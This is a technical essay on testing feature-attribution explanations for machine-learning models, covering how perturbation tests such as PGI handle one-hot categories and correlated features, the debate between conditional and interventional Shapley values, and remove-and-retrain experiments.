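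Combining the housing columns changes the ranking. With the same baseline, the applicant's income contributed 5 points, her missed payment −20 and her address 4. If she rents, housing ranks second with its columns combined, but its highest-ranked column comes fourth when each is ranked separately.

Summing the absolute values instead would give 6.4 for the first version and 19.6 for the second, so the result would again depend on an arbitrary choice. This method also tends to favour features with many categories.

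A signed sum doesn't work for gradients, or for LIME when its coefficients are slopes. The slopes in the first version add up to 16, which is the effect of turning on all four columns together. If a feature had two columns with slopes of 5 and −5, the sum would be zero, even though switching between the categories would change the output by 10. A better score compares the slope of the applicant's own column with the slopes of the other columns. For a renter, the differences are 12, 8 and −4 in both versions. The average of their absolute values, weighted by frequency, is 9.1, which is the average size of a switch's effect in this linear model.

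For models with interactions, even the signed sum is an approximation. SHAP estimates each column's score by mixing the applicant's values with baseline values, which can produce the same impossible combinations as flipping. Treating the columns as a single feature from the start avoids this. Captum, the software library that OpenXAI uses for most of its attribution methods, has an option for this, described in its *Feature Permutation* documentation. The user gives columns that belong together the same number, and the software changes them together.

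### Rare and ordered categories

Redrawing and flipping treat rare values very differently. Suppose 1% of applicants have a past bankruptcy. Under Slack and colleagues' main rule, an applicant without one acquires one in 0.3% of draws, while an applicant with one loses it in 29.7%. The feature's gap is therefore about 100 times larger for the second applicant, even in a linear model where a bankruptcy always lowers the score by the same amount. Redrawing reflects how much the feature varies in the data, which may be what a tester wants, but it understates how much a bankruptcy would change the model's output.

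OpenXAI's rule changes the feature 8% of the time for both applicants, which assigns a bankruptcy to far more applicants than actually have one. The supplement's version of the TalkToModel rule would do so even more often.

Rare changes also make the estimate noisier. With 10,000 draws, redrawing gives the first applicant a bankruptcy only about 30 times, so the standard error is about 18% of the gap.

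Ordered categories, such as five levels of education, fall between the two types. If all levels are equally common, a random redraw is as likely to move someone from the lowest level to the highest as to the next one up. Gaussian noise with rounding makes moves to nearby levels more likely than moves to distant ones, but its effect depends heavily on the number of levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, five levels are 0.25 apart, and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves a person from a middle level in 21% of draws. With three levels, it does so in about 1% of draws.

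A simpler option is to move the person one level up or down with a chosen probability. With five levels, a probability of 0.32 produces the same average movement as the continuous noise. The new value is always valid and close to the original, but people at the lowest or highest level can move in only one direction.

### Two results from OpenXAI

Two results in OpenXAI's published scores would be puzzling if all the features were continuous. For logistic regression, ranking features by gradient gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient.

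| Ranking | Adult, logistic: PGI | PGU | German Credit, logistic: PGI | PGU | German Credit, network: PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| LIME | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| Gradient times input | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| SHAP | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Random | 0.043 | 0.130 | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

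On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, LIME scores better than the true coefficients on both measures. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by true coefficients, so it scores better by departing from the supposedly correct order. If every feature received Gaussian noise, sampling error would be the only possible cause of this result. But sampling error seems unlikely, because the scores are averages over 1,000 people and both methods are tested with the same noise.

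The mixture of feature types is a more plausible cause, though this is an inference. Adult has 13 features, some continuous and some discrete. As the calculations above show, a ranking can do better by placing a binary feature ahead of a continuous one with a larger weight. It can also do better by adapting to each person's position on the S-shaped curve, which the fixed order of the coefficients cannot do. The published scores don't show whether LIME's ranking does either.

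On German Credit, SHAP has the same PGI as the coefficients, although its rank correlation with them is −0.001. As on HELOC, the correlation is probably low partly because SHAP appears to use a baseline of zero. An applicant has at most one non-zero column for each of the 20 original features, so SHAP gives about zero to at least 40 of the 60 columns, whatever their coefficients.

The S-shaped curve may be a further reason for the high PGI. If an applicant's weighted sum is 2, the probability is 0.88. Turning off a column with a weight of 1.5 lowers the probability by 0.26, but turning on another column with the same weight raises it by only 0.09. Ranking by coefficients gives the two columns the same rank, whereas SHAP ranks the active one first. This may make up for the large coefficients that SHAP misses elsewhere.

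The neural network's scores fit this account. German Credit is the only one of the benchmark's eight datasets with one-hot columns, and the only one on which SHAP and gradient times input have a higher PGI than the gradient for the network. But the test set has only about 200 applicants and the standard errors are about 0.004, so the lead could be due to chance. In the logistic model, the coefficients still score better than SHAP on PGU. A high PGI on German Credit is poor evidence that a method has found the features with the largest effects.

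### Capital One's ablation study

*BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined how the treatment of categories affects ablation studies, which replace features in order of importance and measure how much worse the model performs on labelled data. The problem of perturbing categories is the same in tests that measure the change in the model's output.

They ran 1,350 experiments on neural networks trained on one artificial dataset and four public ones, including Adult and German Credit. They compared integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks, with several baselines for each. To perturb a feature, they used one of three replacements:

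| Replacement | Numerical feature | Categorical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Constant median | The column's median | The most common category |
| Marginal | A random value from the column | A random value from the column |
| Maximum distance | The further end of the feature's range | A random different category |

"Testing Feature-Attribution Explanations by Perturbing the Top-Ranked Features" adds up the attributions of a categorical feature's one-hot columns to give the feature a single rank, and replaces its value only with another valid category. The signed sum is appropriate because all three attribution methods measure contribution.

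Each plot also includes three checks. A horizontal line shows the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels. If ablation pushes performance below this line, the inputs have probably become so unusual that the drop is weak evidence about the explanation. A vertical line shows where the first of four meaningless random features appears in the ranking, and performance changes to the right of it deserve little attention. A third curve shows performance when features are replaced in random order.

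In the example that Hameed and colleagues plot, treating each category as one feature made the ablation curve smoother and moved the vertical line to the right. They explain that one-hot encoding creates many columns with little importance, which compresses the informative part of the curve.

Some of that shift is arithmetic. The paper's version of Adult has 14 features, which become about 100 columns after encoding. If an explanation gave importance to just one column per feature, the random features would begin about 13% of the way along the ranking. Combining the columns would move the start of the random features to 78%, even if the explanation were no more accurate. A smoother curve doesn't prove that the ranking is better either. The stronger argument for the treatment is that it avoids impossible inputs.

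The results for maximum distance support that argument indirectly. Hameed and colleagues measured the area between the curves and the horizontal line where the curves fell below it before reaching the vertical line. For explanations of individual predictions, this area averaged 0.024 with maximum distance, compared with 0.007 for the constant median and 0.008 for marginal replacement. But on Adult, performance did not fall below the line even with maximum distance. Hameed and colleagues think this is because most of Adult's features are categorical, and changing a category is much milder than moving a numerical value to the end of its range.

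Capital One released the study's software as a Python package. Its `ablation.utils.transform` module uses a map that records which columns belong to each original feature, and `ablation.explanations` uses such a map to add up the signed attributions. The `ablation.distributions` module raises an error if a user requests Gaussian noise for categorical features, which is safer than silently adding noise to the codes.

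The software keeps categories valid when it perturbs them, but not when it builds baselines for the attribution methods. A one-hot column has a median of 0 unless at least half the applicants belong to that category. In the housing example, all four medians are 0, so the median baseline is an applicant with no housing status. This may be one reason explanations with the median baseline did worse than those with a sample of real training data. On a measure of how far explanations beat a random order, the median baseline averaged 0.081 and the training sample averaged 0.195. It can't be the only reason, because these averages include datasets without categories.

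Users should also avoid the package's mean option for categorical features, which averages the category codes. Hameed and colleagues advise against replacing a value with one that isn't among the feature's categories.

In a later article about the study, Capital One said it hoped to make its ablation tests part of wider frameworks such as OpenXAI. Another benchmark package, XAI-Units, leaves more of the design to its users. Its *Customization Tutorial* shows how to build an artificial dataset with categorical features for testing attribution methods.

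### Making the test usable with categories

The simplest improvement is to treat all the columns of a category as one feature when ranking and perturbing. DFKI's *Helper Functions* calls this choice the scope of a perturbation, which can be a single feature or a larger group such as a patch of an image. A category's columns belong together because they encode one fact. Grouping them also makes $k$ easier to interpret, since the top three features are then three facts about the applicant rather than three columns that may all describe her housing.

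The test should swap the whole category for another valid one. Testers should report how often they swap and how they pick the replacement. Picking replacements in proportion to their frequency avoids filling the test with rare categories, while picking them uniformly shows how the model reacts to each category. In either case, it's better to exclude the current category so that every instance has the same probability of being changed.

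Even valid swaps don't put categories and numbers on a common scale, so a single PGI for both types still depends on the swap probability. The tester can avoid this problem by computing one score by ranking and perturbing only the numerical features and another by doing the same with only the categorical ones, each with its own random ranking for comparison. However, neither score tests whether the explanation was right to rank a numerical feature such as income above a categorical one such as housing.

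To compare features across types, a tester can replace each perturbed value, numerical or categorical, with a random one from its column. A numerical feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 would then move by 0.33 on average and a balanced binary feature by 0.5, a much smaller difference than under Slack and colleagues' rule with $\sigma = 0.05$. However, these changes are too large for the test to measure local sensitivity. Replacing each feature separately can also create implausible combinations, such as a renter with a large mortgage payment, unless the tester draws the new values conditionally on the applicant's other features.

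## Correlated features

Swapping a whole category keeps its columns consistent. Numerical features can also depend on each other, though usually less strictly. For example, applicants' gross and net incomes rise and fall together, but the Gaussian-noise test adds separate random noise to each, so it may raise one while lowering the other.

Suppose both incomes are standardised and have a correlation of $\rho$. The quantity $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ measures how far apart they are, and its standard deviation across applicants is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Adding independent noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to both features changes this quantity by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the correlation. At $\rho = 0.99$, the quantity also has a standard deviation of 0.1 across real applicants, so the noise is within their ordinary variation. When $\rho$ rises to 0.999, that standard deviation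 falls to about 0.03, and the same noise is about three times as large as the variation among real applicants.

If the incomes are normally distributed, 0.3% of real applicants are more than three standard deviations from the average in this direction. Perturbation raises the share:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Share beyond three, noise of 0.1 on both | Share beyond three, random value for one |
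|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 3.4% | 76% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 37% | 92% |

The last column shows the results of replacing gross income with a value drawn at random from the gross incomes in the data. Adding small noise is much safer, but it still produces many strange applicants when two features are nearly copies of each other.

### Three models that agree on real applicants

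The following three models give the same score to anyone whose standardised gross and net incomes are equal. The gaps are for $\sigma = 0.1$, and the last column shows the gap when the same random number is added to both incomes.

| Model | Noise on $x_1$ | Noise on $x_2$ | Independent noise on both | Both moved together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
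| $x_1$ | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For $10x_1 - 9x_2$, the test gives a gap of 1.07, although moving both incomes together changes the score by only 0.08. When the two incomes have a correlation of 0.999, applicants' scores under this model differ from the mean by 0.87 on average. Noise of a tenth of a standard deviation therefore changes a score by more than the typical difference between an applicant's score and the mean.

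The large gap is calculated correctly. If a clerk mistypes the gross income and leaves the net income alone, the score changes by ten times the error. But a pay rise increases both incomes, so the gap of 1.07 is badly misleading for an applicant who gets one.

For $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the test errs in the other direction. Moving either income alone gives a gap of 0.04, half the effect of moving both. An unrelated feature with a weight of 0.6 would have a gap of 0.048 and rank above both incomes, although income as a whole matters more. If training had put all the income weight on $x_1$, gross income would rank first. The order depends on how training happened to divide the weight between two nearly identical columns.

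### True to the model or true to the data

The model $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ is gross income, does not use net income, but net income predicts gross income almost perfectly. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution should give net income a nonzero score.

The dispute mainly concerns Shapley values. Calculating them requires the model's expected output when only some features are known, which means sampling values for the rest. Independent (interventional) sampling draws these values from the data, ignoring the known features. Conditional (observational) sampling draws them from their distribution given the known features.

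*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between conditional and independent sampling with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The model is $f = x_1$ and the input is $(1, 1)$, so the output is 1 and the average output is one half. Under conditional sampling, learning only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from one half to 1, because $x_1$ must then also be 1. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of one quarter, even though the model never uses it, and $x_1$ also gets one quarter. Under independent sampling, $x_1$ gets one half and $x_2$ gets zero.

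Janzing and his co-authors think the conditional answer is a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the output, and one can change any of them without changing the others, even if the real characteristics always change together. Calculating the effect of such a change leads to independent sampling and requires no theory of how gross income affects net income in the world.

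This argument is strong when the question is what the program computes. The usual objection is that independent sampling runs the model on impossible inputs. One can reply that the program's output for those inputs is also part of what it does. This reply works well for a short formula but is less convincing for a neural network, whose output far from its training data may be an accident of training that never affects a real applicant.

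Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) favor the conditional approach in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They treat the expected output as a best guess at the prediction from partial information, and someone who knows the applicant's net income would use it to guess her gross income. In their simulation with three normally distributed features and a linear model, the standard version of KernelSHAP, which samples the unknown features independently of the known ones, had larger errors than all their conditional versions once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a model made of decision trees, the best conditional version reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20.

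These results can't settle the dispute, because Aas and her colleagues measured error against Shapley values defined by conditional sampling. Similarly, Janzing and colleagues found that independent sampling was more accurate for linear models, but they defined each feature's true attribution as its weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is what independent sampling gives.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. They favor independent sampling for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression model on loans from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another. The independent ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost bound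 to happen, because the independent Shapley value in a linear model is exactly the change that such a replacement makes. The result still shows that an applicant would waste effort changing features that get credit only because they are correlated with other features.

They argue for conditional sampling with the example of a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them, chosen at random. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 than ranking them by independent Shapley values. Spreading credit among similar genes is useful here because the biologist doesn't care which of them the lasso picked.

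Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net, which spreads weight among correlated features, and computed independent Shapley values for it. This worked about as well as using conditional Shapley values and took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. For discovery, choosing a suitable model may therefore be better than changing the attribution method.

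Auditing for discrimination is a harder case. A lender may remove ethnicity from its model and still rely on it through postcodes. Conditional Shapley values can reveal such links by giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit, and the other features' shares shrank. They acknowledge that an auditor could find the link from ordinary correlations. The credit alone also doesn't show that the model treats anyone unfairly.

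Both kinds of sampling remain in use, but their labels can be unreliable, so it is safer to check the formula than the name. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which still describes the choice as controversial, lists Aas among the supporters of interventional sampling and Sundararajan and Najmi among the supporters of observational sampling. Chen and colleagues place them the other way round.

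In this dispute, the Gaussian-noise test favors attributions that describe the model. Changing a feature that the model ignores always produces a gap of zero, so a conditional attribution that ranks such a feature highly will have a lower PGI. This is fair if the attribution is supposed to describe what the model computes, but the test measures the wrong thing if the attribution is supposed to show which features carry information about the output.

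### Suppressor variables

A model may also use a feature that doesn't predict the target by itself. Suppose repayment depends only on regular income, but the lender records total income $x_1$, which includes one-off bonuses, and the bonuses separately as $x_2$. If bonuses are unrelated to regular income, they don't predict repayment, but they are useful alongside total income because $x_1 - x_2$ is regular income. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

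Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that such variables make the weights of linear models easy to misread in brain imaging, where one sensor may record a signal plus noise and another only the noise. Wilming and colleagues later examined the same problem in attribution methods.

If regular income and bonuses vary equally, noise of a tenth of each feature's standard deviation produces gaps of 0.11 for total income and 0.08 for bonuses. The bonus is clearly important to the model, and an attribution that omitted it would be unfaithful. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that people with small bonuses repay more often. The test can't reveal this mistake because it uses only the model's outputs, not data on who repaid.

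Conditional sampling doesn't remove the credit either. Take an applicant whose regular income is one standard deviation above average and whose bonus is exactly average. Independent sampling gives total income all the credit, but conditional sampling gives a quarter of it to the bonus, because knowing the bonus tells us that the high total comes from regular income, which we can't tell from total income alone. This is reasonable as an account of information, but it may surprise someone who chose conditional sampling to find the features that predict repayment.

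### Experiments with rising correlation

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a library of artificial datasets in which the experimenter sets the correlation between features. Because their distribution is known, the software can calculate conditional averages exactly, which is rarely possible with real data.

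One of its measures, faithfulness, compares the model's output with the average output given all the features but one, for each feature in turn. It then correlates the sizes of these differences with the attribution's scores. For a neural network trained on data from a linear formula, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9 when the features were independent. As the correlation between features rose, faithfulness generally fell, by up to about 90% for LIME at a correlation of 0.99.

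The decline shows that the methods disagree with a conditional measure, but not that they describe the model worse, because the correlation also changes the measure. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, each predicts the other well, so replacing one changes the output only through the small part that the other can't predict. That part has a correlation of only 0.14 with the feature's deviation from its average, even before taking absolute values. A perfect contribution score from independent sampling would therefore also do badly.

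The same issue affects the comparison between methods. On a nonlinear dataset with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional version of SHAP from Aas and her co-authors scored 0.80 for faithfulness, ordinary SHAP 0.65 and LIME 0.52. The conditional version had an advantage because the measure was conditional too. With a decision tree on artificial data imitating the wine-quality dataset, the two versions of SHAP were practically tied at 0.53. Liu and colleagues also provide independent versions of their measures, and running both would show how much of a decline comes from the choice of sampling.

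Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, examined how models behave when perturbation separates correlated features. They studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and records how much the model's error rises. They generated data from a linear formula with ten features and gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, so their importance scores should have been equal.

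When the features were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. With the correlation, forests and networks ranked the first two features above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still ranked the features correctly, so the error required both correlation and a flexible model, whose behaviour away from the data can differ from the formula it has learned.

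To see why, they trained random forests on data where the outcome depended only on $x_1$ and the correlation with $x_2$ was again 0.9. Shuffling creates cases with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, which rarely occur in the training data. A tree sends such a case to a leaf built for other data. Depending on the tree's splits, that leaf may hold cases where both features are high or cases where both are low, so the prediction depends on $x_2$. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions away from the training data varied a lot between training runs, and this variation also looked like importance.

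The forest does use $x_2$ for those unusual cases, so the result is acceptable if an explanation only has to be true to the model. But few people who read an importance score want to know about cases that never arise. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives examples of cases that shuffling can create, including retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. It proposes restricted shuffles that stay closer to the data, and these were much better at identifying the variables that generated the outcome.

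The results for shuffling only partly apply to small noise. In the simulation by Hooker and Mentch, features ranged from 0 to 1, and near the middle of the range $x_1$ varied by about 0.17 for a given $x_2$, so points perturbed with noise of 0.1 would usually stay among the training data. Hooker and Mentch note that local methods such as gradients and LIME avoid extrapolation but, like small noise, can miss a distant threshold.

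### When equally good models rank features differently

The three income models above would make similar predictions for real applicants but rank the incomes differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about global rankings, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
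- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete if it has no ties.

No ranking can be complete, stable and correct for every model if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Suppose one trained model relies more on gross income and another relies more on net income. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it is wrong for one model. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

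The theorem is almost obvious if the order can reverse, so it is more useful to ask how often that happens. If two correlated features have equal effects and the training procedure treats them alike, each should come first half the time, and two training runs should disagree half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also measured disagreement when the effects differ, but their results conflict. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects 0.2 apart, 48% of comparisons reversed in one table and none did in another. It is therefore unclear how far apart the effects must be for a ranking to be stable.

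Their predictions about the size of the imbalance are also rough. In an idealised calculation for boosted trees, which add one tree at a time to correct earlier errors, the feature chosen first should receive $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of its partner. This ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. In their experiments, the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The theorem doesn't depend on this calculation.

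Conditional Shapley values don't avoid the result when the two features have equal effects and play the same causal role. The supporting experiments used a setting of the SHAP software that, as Caraker and colleagues admit, does not calculate conditional values exactly, so they are weak evidence about features with unequal effects.

A single model can still be explained correctly. Any model without tied features has a faithful and complete ranking, and that ranking can get a good PGI score, but the score applies only to that model. Caraker and colleagues worry that a lender's stated reason for refusing a loan could change from "income" to "debt-to-income ratio" after retraining with a different random seed. The refusal notice is supposed to explain the model that scored the applicant, so either reason could be accurate for its own model. The instability matters much more when someone draws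 a conclusion about lending in general, or when an auditor tests one model and approves its successor without testing it.

They propose averaging the importance scores from at least 25 separately trained models and reporting near-equal features as tied. The result describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may describe the deployed model poorly. If the deployed model uses only gross income, a tie between gross and net income is wrong, and a test on that model would rightly give the explanation a lower score.

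### Moving correlated features together

The simplest remedy is to group strongly correlated features, as with one-hot columns, and add the same noise to each after standardising. Negatively correlated features should move in opposite directions. Shared noise gives a gap of 0.08 for all three income models. Grouping alone isn't enough, since independent noise on the two incomes gave gaps from 0.06 to 1.07.

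Aas and colleagues form groups by defining the distance between two features as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation, then repeatedly merging the closest groups. In data about bank customers and mortgage default, this reduced 28 features to 12 groups. As with the housing columns, a group can rank higher than any of its members. With grouping, the test no longer checks the order within a group. The tester also has to decide how strong a correlation must be before two features count as one, and a lower threshold leaves fewer rankings to compare.

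When the features have a natural order, such as positions along a spectrum, the tester can move neighbours together without fixed groups. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026) did this in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, for programs that estimate the gases in a distant planet's atmosphere from its spectrum. A spectrum consists of measurements in many narrow wavelength bands, called bins, and nearby bins tend to rise and fall together. The method moves the chosen bin by a fixed amount and its neighbours by smaller amounts that follow a Gaussian, or bell, curve, without adding random noise.

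They compared this with changing one bin at a time, using an 18-bin Hubble telescope spectrum of the planet HD 209458 b. They changed each bin by six different amounts, so each method required 108 runs of the program.

| Result for HD 209458 b | One bin at a time | Neighbours together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change that the program's best-fitting spectrum could reproduce | 33% | 76% |
| Average correlation between water results from different sizes of change | 0.27 | 0.69 |
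| Correlation of water results with a reference, from worst to best | 0.32 to 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.81 |

The reference in the last row is a calculation, from the physical model, of which bins should matter for water. The first row is the best evidence that the remedy worked as intended. When only one bin moved, the program mostly treated the change as measurement error, because no atmosphere in its physical model could produce it. Some of the improvement in the other rows may have a simpler explanation, which is that moving several bins changes the spectrum more and so stands out more from the program's own random variation.

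A gas can absorb light in several distant bands, which a single bell curve doesn't connect. A wide curve blurs the result, while a narrow one brings back the original problem. Clarke and colleagues chose the width from the correlations in simulated spectra and advise others to repeat that check. At an average of 36 minutes per run, 108 runs take about 65 hours of computing. Most tabular data isn't ordered the way a spectrum is, so a tester can't assume that adjacent columns are correlated.

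Correlated noise is a more general option. Instead of independent random numbers, the tester draws noise with the data's own correlation matrix $\Sigma$, multiplied by $\sigma^2$. For standardised features and a linear model with weights $w$, the gap from perturbing every feature is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.999, this gives 0.087 for $10x_1 - 9x_2$ and 0.080 for the other two income models. The noise still makes the incomes differ slightly, but only in proportion to how much they differ among real applicants.

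A problem arises when only one of the two features is in the top $k$. If gross income receives noise and net income stays fixed, this breaks their correlation, as before. If net income changes with gross income, the test perturbs a feature outside the top $k$. For a model that uses only net income, gross income would then get a gap of about 0.08 even though the model ignores it. In designing the noise, the tester must again choose between being true to the model and being true to the data.

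Conditional sampling replaces the top-k features with values drawn from their distribution given the features that stay fixed. For two standardised, normally distributed features, the new $x_1$ has a mean of $\rho x_2$ and a variance of $1 - \rho^2$. The new inputs are realistic if the assumed distribution is right. But if a feature has a close copy, its new value stays close to the original. At a correlation of 0.99, its average gap is only 14% of the gap for an independent feature with the same weight. If the copy is exact, perturbing either feature alone gives a gap of zero, even if the two together determine every prediction.

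Conditional sampling thus has opposite effects in Shapley values and in PGI. It gives Shapley credit to a copy that the model ignores, because the copy's value is informative. In PGI, it reduces the measured effect of the feature that the model uses, because the copy keeps that feature's value from changing. An attribution that ranks both copies last may score well at small $k$. Hooker and Mentch found the same reduction in conditional permutation importance. They showed that dividing by the feature's remaining variance corrects it for linear models, but this restores the ranking by weight that independent perturbation gives. In general, they recommend perturbing pairs of features jointly and then retraining the model, which raises separate problems.

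The sampler is also hard to build. Aas and colleagues tried four kinds. The first assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. The second keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes a normal pattern only for the dependence between features. The third reuses training cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the input on the fixed features. The fourth uses the third when at most three features are fixed and one of the first two otherwise, because few training cases closely match the input on many features. No sampler was best on all the data. The first did best on normally distributed data, and the third did best on data with two separate clusters.

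Columns with many categories are even harder to sample, especially with samplers that assume a normal distribution. But a test needs fewer conditional distributions than an exact Shapley calculation. With 20 features, Shapley values involve about a million sets of known features, while PGI for one ranking involves at most 20. A tester could therefore use a more careful sampler and check it by holding back some real cases and seeing whether a classifier can tell them from the sampled ones. If it easily can, the test is still running the model on unrealistic inputs.

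## Experiments that delete features and retrain the model

A tester can train the model to handle unrealistic inputs instead of making the perturbed inputs more realistic. Researchers working on images did this to address what became the standard objection to deletion tests. If deleting the top-ranked features changes the output, the cause may be the lost information, or the model may not have been trained on inputs like the altered one.

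Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a standard network that correctly classifies 76.68% of the photographs in the ImageNet collection, and replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. The network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the necessary information, and the original network failed mainly because such pictures were unfamiliar.

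The errors can also be biased towards one answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Its answer changed to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible. A deletion test on this network would count the irrelevant parts as important.

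This objection applies much less to small noise. If a feature is standardised and normally distributed, replacing it with its mean moves it by 0.8 standard deviations on average, while adding noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves it by 0.08. But the noise also removes almost no information, since the noisy value still accounts for 99% of the variance in the true one. A model retrained on noisy data would do nearly as well as before, so the noise test can't show what the model would do without the feature.

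Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same trade-off among 11 ways of replacing pixels. The replacements that removed more information also produced images further from anything in the training data, as measured inside the network. Realistic replacements can also put back the feature that was deleted. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the deleted background will probably add more snow, and the network's output won't change.

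### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues called their solution ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
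4. Do the same for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, training five networks at each level and averaging their accuracy.

If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly, because the new network can't learn from deleted information. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which finds edges in a picture without using a network. They created 540 altered datasets from three photograph collections, including versions that kept the top pixels and deleted the rest. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

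Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two did better, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

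They also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. All 16 contained the same random noise in different amounts. They ranked the 12 uninformative features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

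They concluded that retraining is necessary, but the example also supports the conclusion that the two tests measure different things. A linear model fitted to this data uses the 12 features to subtract the disturbance from the other four, just as the credit model in the suppressor example subtracts bonuses from total income. The test without retraining correctly showed that the original model depends on the 12 features. ROAR correctly showed that the data can be predicted without them, because a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone.

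### A different model with different habits

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the attributions describe. *GANMEX*, a 2020 paper on explanations that compare two classes, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset.

The difference matters most when features are correlated. Suppose gross and net income have a correlation of 0.99, and the credit model uses only gross income. If a tester deletes gross income and retrains, the new model can use net income to explain 98% of the variance in the old scores. Accuracy barely falls, so gross income looks unimportant even though it is the only feature the original model used.

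Hooker and colleagues suggested testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once no copy of the information remains. That helps only if the ranking puts all the copies near the top. A correct attribution for this credit model ranks net income last, so ROAR would give it a poor score. For models that explicitly select features, they recommended hiding the ignored features from the retrained model too. This would fix the income example, but a neural network seldom ignores an input completely.

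### Leakage through the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of removal. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the positions of the missing pixels give it extra cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a blank area on that side. A new network can use the position of the blank area to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a bad score.

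To measure how much this matters in practice, they trained networks on masks alone, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution would remove. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, networks trained on one method's masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full pictures.

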